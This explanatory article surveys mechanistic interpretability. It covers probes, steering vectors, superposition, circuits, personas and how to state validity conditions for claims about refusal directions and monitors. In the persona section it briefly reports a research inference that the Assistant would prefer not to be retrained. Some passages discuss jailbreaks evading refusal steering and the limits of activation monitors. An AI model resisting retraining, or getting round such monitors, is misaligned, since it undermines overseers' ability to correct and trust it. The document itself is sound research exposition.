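# When interpretability abstractions hold and where they break: linear representations, features, circuits and personas

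## What are the four abstractions, and what does each predict?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to continue text. Developers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns from it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what it has learned by studying the numbers inside the trained network as well as the text it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard, under which people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another goal such as controlling it.

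Nobody can follow the billions of numbers inside a model one at a time, so researchers use abstractions, which are simplified descriptions of the model's internals that should predict or explain its behaviour. Four are widely used: linear representations, features, circuits and personas. Each discards most of the detail, so it is useful only where that detail makes little difference.

### Tokens, layers and activations

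A model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up information about the noun "it" refers to. The second, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately using many simple units called neurons.

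Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its own output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the total after the attention part has made its addition. (The formula omits a rescaling step.) Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component put into it. After the last layer the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

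An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. A model with 60 layers computes 60,000 activations for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

### Reading and intervening

The basic tool for reading activations is the probe, a simple classifier. A researcher collects activations from texts that have some property and texts that lack it, fits the classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on texts not used in the fitting. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version to study what individual layers contribute. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the total measures how far the activation extends along it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information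 about the property, but not that the model uses it.

To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to intervene by changing an activation partway through the computation and running the remaining layers on the altered value. Ablation is an intervention that removes something, so the researcher must choose what to replace it with. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares zeros, an average value, a noisy value and a value from another input ("resampling"). Zeros are the simplest to insert, but most networks were not trained with them, so part of any effect may come from the zeros being unusual. Resampled values at least occur naturally.

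Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a second, "corrupted" prompt replaces Dallas with Oakland. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes between the two directions of copying. Copying from the Dallas run into the Oakland run shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer "Austin", while copying from Oakland into Dallas shows which are necessary for it. The results can differ when two components can each produce the answer alone, because restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one doesn't remove it.

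Steering adds a vector to a model's activations, often at every token, to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. Researchers usually state the vector's strength as a fraction of the activations' typical norm. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used the directions found by probes for both steering and measurement.

### Linear representations

A linear representation is a concept encoded as a direction, or a flat subspace, in a model's activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) connects the idea's prominence to 2013 work on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen", as if adding the same vector would turn any male word into its female counterpart. Researchers have since defined linearity in several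 competing ways, but most versions predict that an activation's component along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding more of the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept.

Fear in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, is a good small example. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion. They used 171 emotions and 100 topics, with 12 stories per topic for each emotion. They averaged the activations over all the stories for one emotion, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across emotions and removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, which left one vector per emotion.

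*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, describes a test of the reading half. The model received messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, with only the dose changed between versions. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the reading on the "afraid" vector rose and the reading on the "calm" vector fell. Since the wording was otherwise the same, the "afraid" vector is unlikely to be tracking frightening words.

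To test the writing half, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model repeatedly choose between two activities from a set of 64, then converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the more closely a vector's readings tracked the model's preferences, the more steering with that vector shifted them (a correlation of 0.85).

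A single direction leaves out everything in the activation at right angles to it. The "afraid" vector may also include other things that tend to accompany fear in the stories, and the researchers think some of this contamination probably remains. The abstraction still makes two testable predictions, either of which could hold without the other. On new kinds of text, the vector's reading should be high when fear is relevant and low when it is not, and steering with the vector should shift behaviour the way it did before.

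### Features and superposition

The "afraid" vector concerns one concept that researchers named in advance. Feature descriptions are more ambitious, because they try to account for the whole activation. A feature is a proposed unit of representation, usually a direction with a human-readable label, and the claim is that any activation h is roughly a weighted sum of features,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

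where each φ is a feature's direction, each α is its strength on the current input, and most of the strengths are zero. Lee and colleagues cite a well-known case from 2024, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning it up steered the model's text towards the bridge.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than each representing one feature. The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the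 two most important and dropped the other three. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours, but rare features interfere less because they seldom occur together. Whether large language models also use superposition remains a hypothesis. If they do, researchers need a method other than inspecting neurons to recover the directions. This is the usual reason for training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary.

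In the smallest case the cost of interference comes out exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, store two features in a single number. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), independently, and is on with probability p. The stored number is the first minus the second. A positive value means that the first is on, a negative value that the second is on, and zero that both are off. This reading goes wrong only when both are on and cancel out, which happens with probability p². Dividing that error by a feature's variance, p(1 − p), gives the share of the variance that the reading misses, p/(1 − p). The share that it recovers is the remainder:

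R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

When each feature is on 1% of the time, the reading recovers 99% of the variance. It recovers 89% when each is on 10% of the time, and none at 50%. A purely linear reading, with no cut-off at zero, recovers at most half, however rare the features are. So whether this number "contains" two usable features depends on the inputs and on how it is read.

In a real model, a list of features leaves out any part of the activation that the sum of those features doesn't reproduce. The labels are also incomplete, because people or other models write them after looking at examples of text on which the feature is active. Such a list implies three predictions: a feature will be active on new text when, and only when, its label applies; changing the feature's strength will change the model's behaviour in the way the label suggests; and replacing the original activation with the sum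 will barely change the model's output.

### Circuits

Features describe what a model has represented at some point in its computation, and circuits describe how the model gets from one point to the next. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The components can be attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer), MLP layers or features.

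Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might get there in two steps, by way of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features in place of the MLP neurons, and traced which features drove which others on this prompt. They found a chain from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas together with "capital" to Austin, as well as a more direct shortcut operating alongside it.

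Since the chain came from the stand-in, the researchers then tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. In a more telling test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

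The diagram behind this account is heavily simplified. It takes the attention patterns of the original run as given, so it cannot explain why the model moved information from one word to another. It includes "error nodes" for whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce, which nobody can interpret, and the researchers pruned the weaker connections. It also describes only one prompt, whereas other circuit research looks for a set of components that reproduces a behaviour across a whole dataset of prompts. The natural test of such a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour persists. Both kinds of circuit predict that changing an intermediate step should change the output in the specific way the circuit implies.

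### Personas

A persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour that people can describe as a character or trait. Of the four abstractions, it is the most familiar and the furthest from the network's arithmetic. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant" that users interact with.

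Such a description could be useful even if nothing inside the model corresponded to it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for an internal counterpart in three openly available models. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged its activations over up to 1,200 responses per role. They then subtracted the average across roles from the model's average activations during its default behaviour, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Asked to act as a lawyer, an unsteered model would typically say that it was a language model able to give legal advice. When steered slightly away from the Assistant end of the axis, the models more often took on such roles completely. Steering them further often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

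On ordinary chat responses, the main directions of variation between roles accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the response. Knowing a model's persona also reveals little about what the model knows or how it works out an answer, and Marks and colleagues leave open how completely a persona describes even the model's aims.

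The persona abstraction predicts how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tried. For example, Marks and colleagues infer from the Assistant's preference not to answer harmful requests that it would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. The prediction fails if the model acts out of character, or shows one character in conversation and another when it is running software.

### An abstraction with a known error

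Relativity replaced Newton's mechanics as the more accurate theory over a century ago, but physicists still use Newton's mechanics safely because they know how large its errors are. Newton's formula for momentum, mass times velocity, gives a value that is too low by the fraction 1 − √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. The error is less than one part in a trillion for an airliner, 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, 13% at half the speed of light, and 56% at nine tenths. An engineer who can accept an error of 1% can calculate that the formula is accurate enough up to about 14% of the speed of light, without testing anything at that speed.

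Interpretability abstractions seldom come with an error estimate of this kind. The example of two features stored in one number has one only because its designers chose how to store the features and how often each would occur. In a trained model, nobody knows the full list of features or how often they occur together. Developers also keep replacing their models, and a result for one model need not hold for the next. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where researchers keep studying the same universe as they gather evidence.

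Experiments can measure how well the "afraid" vector works on stories and short messages, but no formula gives its accuracy six hours into an automated coding session. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which researchers established a claim and the inputs on which someone relies on it. Such shifts matter a great deal in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic suggests that developers could monitor the desperation and panic vectors for early warning of misbehaviour. A safety case that relied on such a monitor would have to put a bound on the monitor's errors in conversations quite unlike the stories the vectors came from.

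## What must a validity condition state?

A validity condition states the model, location in the computation, inputs, interventions and error tolerance for which someone claims that an abstraction holds. The sentence "the model represents fear as a direction" specifies none of these. The tested range is the part of the condition that experiments have covered. People often claim more than they have tested, and a written condition lets readers see how far the claim extends beyond the tested range.

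### Model, location, concept and inputs

Lee and colleagues found that researchers mostly rely on a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which *some* features are directions. No counterexample can refute this version, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question is not one of those that are directions. Lee and colleagues propose that each claim should concern a single feature and specify the model, the location and the inputs on which to evaluate it.

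A validity condition must specify the model checkpoint, because further training changes the weights. It must also give the location as both a layer and a token position. For instance, the emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were built from activations from the 50th token of each story onward, so their construction gives no reason to trust a reading on the first word of a message.

A validity condition must also state how the concept is defined and which inputs were tested. Lee and colleagues cite a small model that learned the board game Othello from game records. Linear probes identified the pieces on the board with 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", but with 99% accuracy when they were "mine" and "yours". Results can also vary with the inputs. The accuracy of GloVe word vectors on "king is to queen" analogies was 75% in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

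The formal definition that Lee and colleagues propose adds a measure of error and a limit on it. Let h(x) be the activation at the chosen location for input x, and let y(x) be the correct label. The concept has a linear representation there if some weights W and offset b satisfy

E_(x∼D)[ loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ] ≤ ε.

The left side is a linear probe's average loss over inputs from the distribution D, and ε is the tolerance. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, then ε = 0.05 means the probe must be right at least 95% of the time.

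This covers only what they call the formation of a representation. For the model to use the representation, their definition also requires that a specified intervention on h(x) change the output as the corresponding change in the concept implies.

### What kind of object is a direction?

A claim can name all of this and still be ambiguous, because researchers use "direction" for several mathematical objects. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives an example from a 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who took the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. In one experiment they added this vector to the model's activations, so its length affected the result. In another they removed the part of each activation that lay along the vector, so its length did not matter. Both interventions worked, and the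 study presented them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments but argue that this conclusion is stronger than either one supports. A validity condition has to state a strength for adding the vector but not for removing it.

A probe's weights and a steering vector are also different objects, although software stores both as lists of the same length. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and someone rewrites the model to double the second coordinate and halve the later weights that read it. The model's outputs stay the same. A steering vector of (1, 1) must become (1, 2) to make the same change in the new units. Probe weights of (1, 1) must become (1, ½) to give the same reading. Their cosine similarity, a common measure of whether directions agree, falls from 1 to 0.8.

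Yao and colleagues therefore want researchers to state, for every claim, which rewritings should leave it true. Such a collection of transformations, which can be combined and undone, is called a group. If the group contains all invertible linear changes of coordinates, researchers can still say which subspace a set of activations spans, but they can no longer compare angles. Rotations and uniform rescaling both preserve angles, but rescaling changes lengths, so a steering strength has meaning only relative to a stated scale.

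The model's design rules out some choices of group. In attention, the model multiplies a "query" vector from one token with a "key" vector from another to decide how much information to move between them. Certain matched changes to the weights alter every query and key but leave all these products the same. Angles between queries are therefore a property of the particular weights, not of the function those weights compute. These changes don't affect the residual stream, so they give no reason to doubt angles measured there.

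Yao and colleagues agree that users run one particular set of weights and that its angles are real, but they point out that a claim about those angles covers only that checkpoint until someone has examined other training runs. That may be enough for a developer who wants to monitor a single deployed model.

### Intervening and translating

Lee and colleagues' definition puts no number on how closely the model's output must follow an intervention. A theory called causal abstraction does, and it applies to circuits and whole algorithms as well as to single directions. It compares two causal models, each of which is a set of variables with rules for computing some from others. The detailed model L might be a neural network, and the simple model H a short algorithm. One map, τ, translates states of L into states of H. Another, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Geiger,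 Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, call H an exact transformation of L if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm. Mathematicians say intervening and translating commute, meaning their order makes no difference.

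The main example in Geiger and colleagues is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm stores one true-or-false variable for each pair and then compares them. The researchers built a small network by hand in which four neurons correspond to each variable. On the input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so both the algorithm and the network answer "false".

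Suppose we run the network on a different input that ends in two triangles, and copy the values of the second pair's four neurons from that run into the first run. This corresponds to switching the algorithm's second variable to "true", which changes its answer to "true". The network's answer changes as well. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, and so 81³ = 531,441 ways to take the main input and each pair's neurons from separate runs. The researchers' code checks that the condition holds for the permitted interventions.

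Nobody can check every possible input, and abstractions of language models are rarely exact. An approximate version of the condition must also specify how to measure the distance between the two results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, that combines the distances into one number.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The detailed model adds two whole numbers, and the simple one adds only multiples of ten, so the translation rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 and 25, adding and then rounding gives 30, and so does rounding and then adding. For 17 and 25, adding first gives 40 and rounding first gives 30. The results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5.

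That figure depends heavily on the inputs. If every number ends in 4 or less, the error is always 0, and if every number ends in 5 or more, it is always 10. A researcher who tested only numbers of the first kind would conclude that the simple model was exact.

An average can also hide rare failures. A monitor that is right in 99% of tests has the same average error whether the other 1% are scattered at random or all come from one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). Geiger and colleagues mention a stricter measure, the largest error over all interventions, and note that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some inputs but not others. For a language model, though, testing can reveal only the largest error found so far. A practical compromise is to set a separate tolerance for each kind of input that matters.

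The outcome measure must be specified with the same care. A common choice is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of copying interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes explanations that give the same outputs as the model from those whose intermediate steps also closely match the model's activations, over a stated distribution of data. Two algorithms can produce identical outputs by different steps, so matching outputs do not establish that the steps match.

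### Which translations to allow

The commuting condition does not limit how complicated the translation may be. In practice most researchers use linear maps, often rotations of the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, if a network solves a task, then for any algorithm that solves the task, some map aligns the network perfectly with it. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. The network also needs enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

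Intuitively, an activation unique to one input identifies that input. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's variables from the activation, and can turn any change in those variables into an activation that happens to produce the right answer. This works even if the network does not implement the algorithm, because the map does.

The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train them. They fitted a non-linear map between the two-variable algorithm and a three-layer network with random, untrained weights, using a numerical version of the matching-pairs task. The task has only two possible answers, and interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80%.

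They then tested four Pythia language models, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each prompt introduced two people and ended as one was giving something to the other, whose name was the correct continuation. The algorithm had a single intermediate variable that recorded the order of the names. With non-linear maps, models with random weights reached 100% accuracy at every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

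The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect results from the start of training. Linear maps improved roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. The choice of map also affected conclusions about where the variables were. In the matching-pairs network, linear maps worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which might suggest that the variables were no longer there, but the difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

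A high accuracy therefore means little unless the validity condition also states which maps the researcher considered. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but rules out concepts that a model encodes nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these two concerns. Testing on new inputs helps if they differ enough from the training inputs. The 100% scores came from held-out prompts, so an ordinary test set did not expose the problem, but accuracy was low when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training.

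Philosophers have debated a similar problem for decades. On early accounts, a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links its states to the computation's states, but critics objected that such mappings are too easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect this debate to neural networks in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, and argue that the most productive approach to it is through generalisation and prediction. The experiment with new names fits this view, because the map failed when it had to predict something outside its training data.

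### Three kinds of evidence about refusal

A well-specified claim still needs evidence of the right kind. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow three terms from causal inference, the study of how to infer causes from data. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. The intervention class is the set of manipulations that the claim concerns. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. They illustrate this last term with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them does not show which one it is, but testing them with a magnet does.

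They sort evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder", whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence on one rung does not in general support claims on the next rung up. They work through refusal as an example.

For association, a researcher records activations h at some layer for prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, then asks whether h helps to predict refusal:

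P(refuse | h) ≠ P(refuse).

A successful probe shows that one can decode refusal from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode another concept that influences both h and the decision, and that hypothesis belongs to the same equivalence class.

For intervention, the researcher replaces h with a chosen value h̃ and compares the rates of refusal:

P(refuse | do(h := h̃)) ≠ P(refuse).

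The "do" means the experimenter set the value. If the rates differ, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. Other components might have the same effect, so the result does not identify a unique refusal mechanism. It also does not show that the effect will persist with new jailbreaks.

The counterfactual question concerns a single run, and its answer applies only to that run. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds on a particular prompt, a researcher might ask what change in the activation would have made the model refuse. Joshi and colleagues argue that such an answer also requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed, and that researchers can seldom verify counterfactual claims at present.

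Anyone with access to the model can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and replace the activation with another vector, which settles what would have happened with that particular vector. But people usually want to know something less precise, such as whether the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful. Nobody knows exactly which activation that would have involved, or what else would have been different.

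Authors often describe their results in terms that suit a higher rung. Joshi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases the wording could imply more than the method supports, as when a paper reports a successful probe by saying that the model "encodes" something. A more lenient count gave 47%. Seven language models that classified the same claims agreed only moderately. The study also measures how readers might interpret a phrase, not whether the results are sound, and an author who writes "the circuit" may mean only the one the paper found.

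### The refusal claim written out

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a steering vector makes a model refuse when a jailbreak would otherwise succeed. A complete validity condition might look like the following example, which uses invented details. A real condition would need to be about as specific.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | The released weights of one named chat model, with no further training or compression |
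| Layer and token position | The residual stream after layer 15, at every token of the request and the reply |
| Definition of the concept | A reply is a refusal if two human raters agree that it gives none of the requested help |
| Input distribution | Single requests in English of up to 500 tokens from a named collection, half harmless and half harmful, with each harmful request inside a jailbreak of type A, B or C |
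| Permitted interventions | Adding the vector at half the activations' typical norm, and nothing else |
| Translation map | Adding the vector counts as switching "refuse" on; the vector is the average activation on 1,000 refused prompts minus that on 1,000 answered ones, fixed before testing |
| Outcome measure | The share of harmful requests that the model refuses, separately for each type of jailbreak, and the share of harmless requests that it refuses |
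| Error tolerance | At least 95% of harmful requests for every type of jailbreak, and at most 2% of harmless ones |

This claim is about an intervention. Its estimand is the refusal rate with the vector added, so it does not show whether the vector plays any part in the model's ordinary refusals. The limit on refusals of harmless requests rules out a vector that meets the first target by making the model refuse everything.

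If the developer has tested only jailbreaks of types A and B, then type C is inside the validity condition but untested, and the developer should explain why the same result is expected there. A request in Welsh, or one that comes ten turns into a conversation, is outside the condition. A failure on such a request would not refute the claim, but the claim also gives no reason to rely on the vector there. A developer can always make the claim easier to support by narrowing the condition, but this makes the claim less useful.

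### Is it enough that a method works?

Some researchers think interpretability work should focus less on what a method has found and more on whether the method is useful. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for this in a December 2025 essay, "A pragmatic vision for interpretability". As Joshi and colleagues describe this position, researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. Internal measures, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations, would not count as progress.

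This view has considerable merit. The experiments with random networks show that a high internal score can mean little, and a steering vector that reliably prevents harm is useful even if nobody knows what it represents.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out other explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. For example, if every harmful prompt in a benchmark is a command and every harmless one is a question, a probe that detects commands would score as well as one that detects harm, even though it would miss harmful questions from users. The score would not show which probe the developer had.

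Researchers can work out in advance what must be true of the data for a method to recover a concept. They have proved that one kind of autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in some respects, recovers the concepts that vary across the pairs, though not their order or scale. It cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together, so a developer can check whether they vary independently before relying on the result.

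How much a method has to identify also depends on its purpose. Sorting prompts into two classes requires only that a linear boundary separates them. Steering may require only finding the subspace that contains the concept, but editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying its individual components.

Such proofs also have limits. The result about autoencoders does not establish that the model uses the concepts they recover. Showing that requires an intervention. The result's assumptions might also hold for the research data but not for real conversations. A pragmatist can fix the faulty benchmark without theory, by adding harmful questions and harmless commands. Where developers can collect inputs similar to those the system will receive, broad testing may largely remove the need for theory.

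Researchers cannot test a method on inputs they cannot collect, such as jailbreaks that people invent after the model's release. A test score supports a claim about such inputs only if there is also reason to think that whatever made the method succeed in the test will still be present. Transportability, a theory from causal inference, describes when this reasoning is sound. It requires an explicit account of how the new setting differs from the old one, and Joshi and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted it.

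## When does a direction stand for a concept?

Probes and steering vectors both rely on the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues distinguish three versions of it. The strong version is that every feature a network uses is a direction, so one counterexample refutes it. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but gives no reason to expect a direction for any particular concept. The causal version concerns what happens to a model's output when one concept changes and others stay the same.

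### Reading, writing and the last layer

The standard account of the causal version comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, and separate three things people mean by calling it linear:

- In the subspace form, the step from "man" to "woman" points the same way as the step from "king" to "queen".
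- In the measurement form, a linear probe can read the concept, such as whether a text is in English or French.
- In the intervention form, adding a vector changes the concept. After "He is the", for example, the right vector makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the language.

At the last layer, a short calculation connects the three. The model has a vector u for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the final activation h by each of these vectors to get a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

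P(y) = exp(h·u_y) / Σ_z exp(h·u_z).

When we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the sum cancels, which leaves

log[P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u_queen − u_king).

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are a linear function of h. Adding a vector v to h changes them by v·(u_queen − u_king), whatever the prompt. If u_woman − u_man is parallel to u_queen − u_king, a v that raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" also raises those of "woman" against "man".

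Angles depend on the choice of coordinates here too, because matched changes to the activations and token vectors leave every probability the same, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. They estimate this measure of angle, which they call the causal inner product, from the covariance of the token vectors. But right angles are weak evidence that this choice is correct. Lee and colleagues cite later work in which even random vectors were nearly perpendicular under this kind of rescaling.

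The calculation works because only the softmax comes after h. An activation at layer 20 of a 60-layer model still has to pass through 40 nonlinear layers of attention and MLPs, so the same added vector can have different effects on different prompts. The proofs therefore don't cover middle layers, where most people put their probes and where experiments usually find the clearest linear structure. In one study of six concepts, including refusal and sycophancy, probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of 28, but several of the known nonlinear representations appeared at the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem. For now, a developer who puts a probe in a middle layer has to justify it with experiments.

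### Concepts, datasets and training frequency

Whether a linear probe finds a concept can depend on how the concept is defined. In the Othello model, linear probes did far better with "mine" and "yours" than with "black" and "white", probably because a piece's colour depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is. A piece is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. No linear probe can compute this from one direction for "mine" and another for whose turn it is. The activation still contains the colour, but a linear probe works well only if the concept is defined in the form the model uses.

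Two studies can also use one name for different concepts. Park and colleagues use "gender" to mean the difference between words like "king" and "queen", while researchers studying Claude 3 Sonnet looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Finding a direction for one is not evidence of a direction for the other. The dataset matters even when the concept stays the same, as the GloVe analogy tests showed.

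Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found a condition that someone with the training data can check by counting. They studied factual relations, such as the one that links Miles Davis to the trumpet. For each relation they looked for one linear map from the subject's activation s at a middle layer to the final activation o, from which the model predicts the answer:

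o ≈ W s + b.

To find W, they calculated the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each number in o changes with each number in s. They averaged it over eight examples of the relation and rescaled the result. They then used the map to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis, and counted how often this worked.

In the two OLMo models tested, the success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. The correlation was only 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the object's. Average success passed 90% at about 1,000 joint appearances in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, the stage of training made little difference once the number of joint appearances was high enough.

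A model can recall facts well without representing them linearly. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but edits that assume a linear representation worked only 44% of the time. On average, a star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times in the training data.

These thresholds come from three fairly small models and 24 relations, and we don't yet know whether frequency itself causes the linearity. They are also of little direct use for a model whose training data is secret. Merullo and colleagues tried to predict how often a term had appeared in training data from how well the linear maps worked. Their predictor, fitted on OLMo, was within a factor of ten for 65% of the terms tested in GPT-J, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's accuracy and confidence. Some errors were much larger, such as a factor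 of 346 for the constellation Boötes.

### Adding days on a circle

Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong version. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lie on a circle. Numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, can encode a token's position in concentric layers, so that distance from the centre matters as well as direction.

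The days make a good worked example. Put Monday at an angle of 0° on a circle of radius 1, and each later day 360/7 ≈ 51.4° further round. Going three days forward means rotating by φ = 154.3°:

(x, y) → (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ).

Saturday is at (−0.22, −0.97). The rotation takes it to (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday, the correct answer.

Suppose a researcher wants a steering vector for "three days later" and takes the difference between Thursday and Monday, (−1.90, 0.43). Adding this to Monday gives Thursday by construction. Adding it to Saturday gives (−2.12, −0.54), which is more than twice as far from the centre as any real day, and the nearest day is Friday instead of Tuesday. Averaging the differences over all seven starting days would not help, because they add up to zero.

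However, a probe can easily read the day. Each day scores 1 along its own direction and no other day scores above 0.62, so a probe with a threshold of 0.8 never makes a mistake. Linearity therefore holds in its measurement form but fails in its intervention form. For the subspace form, the steps between days lie in the same plane but point in different directions.

Whether the circle is a counterexample therefore depends partly on definitions. It refutes the claim that every concept is a single direction, but the circle lies in a plane, which is a flat subspace, and rotation by a fixed angle is a linear map. Computing "four days after Saturday" is harder if the number of days can vary, because the model then has to multiply coordinates that depend on the day by coordinates that depend on the number, which no fixed linear map can do. If values are encoded as concentric shells, even a linear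 probe can fail, because no flat boundary separates an inner shell from one that surrounds it.

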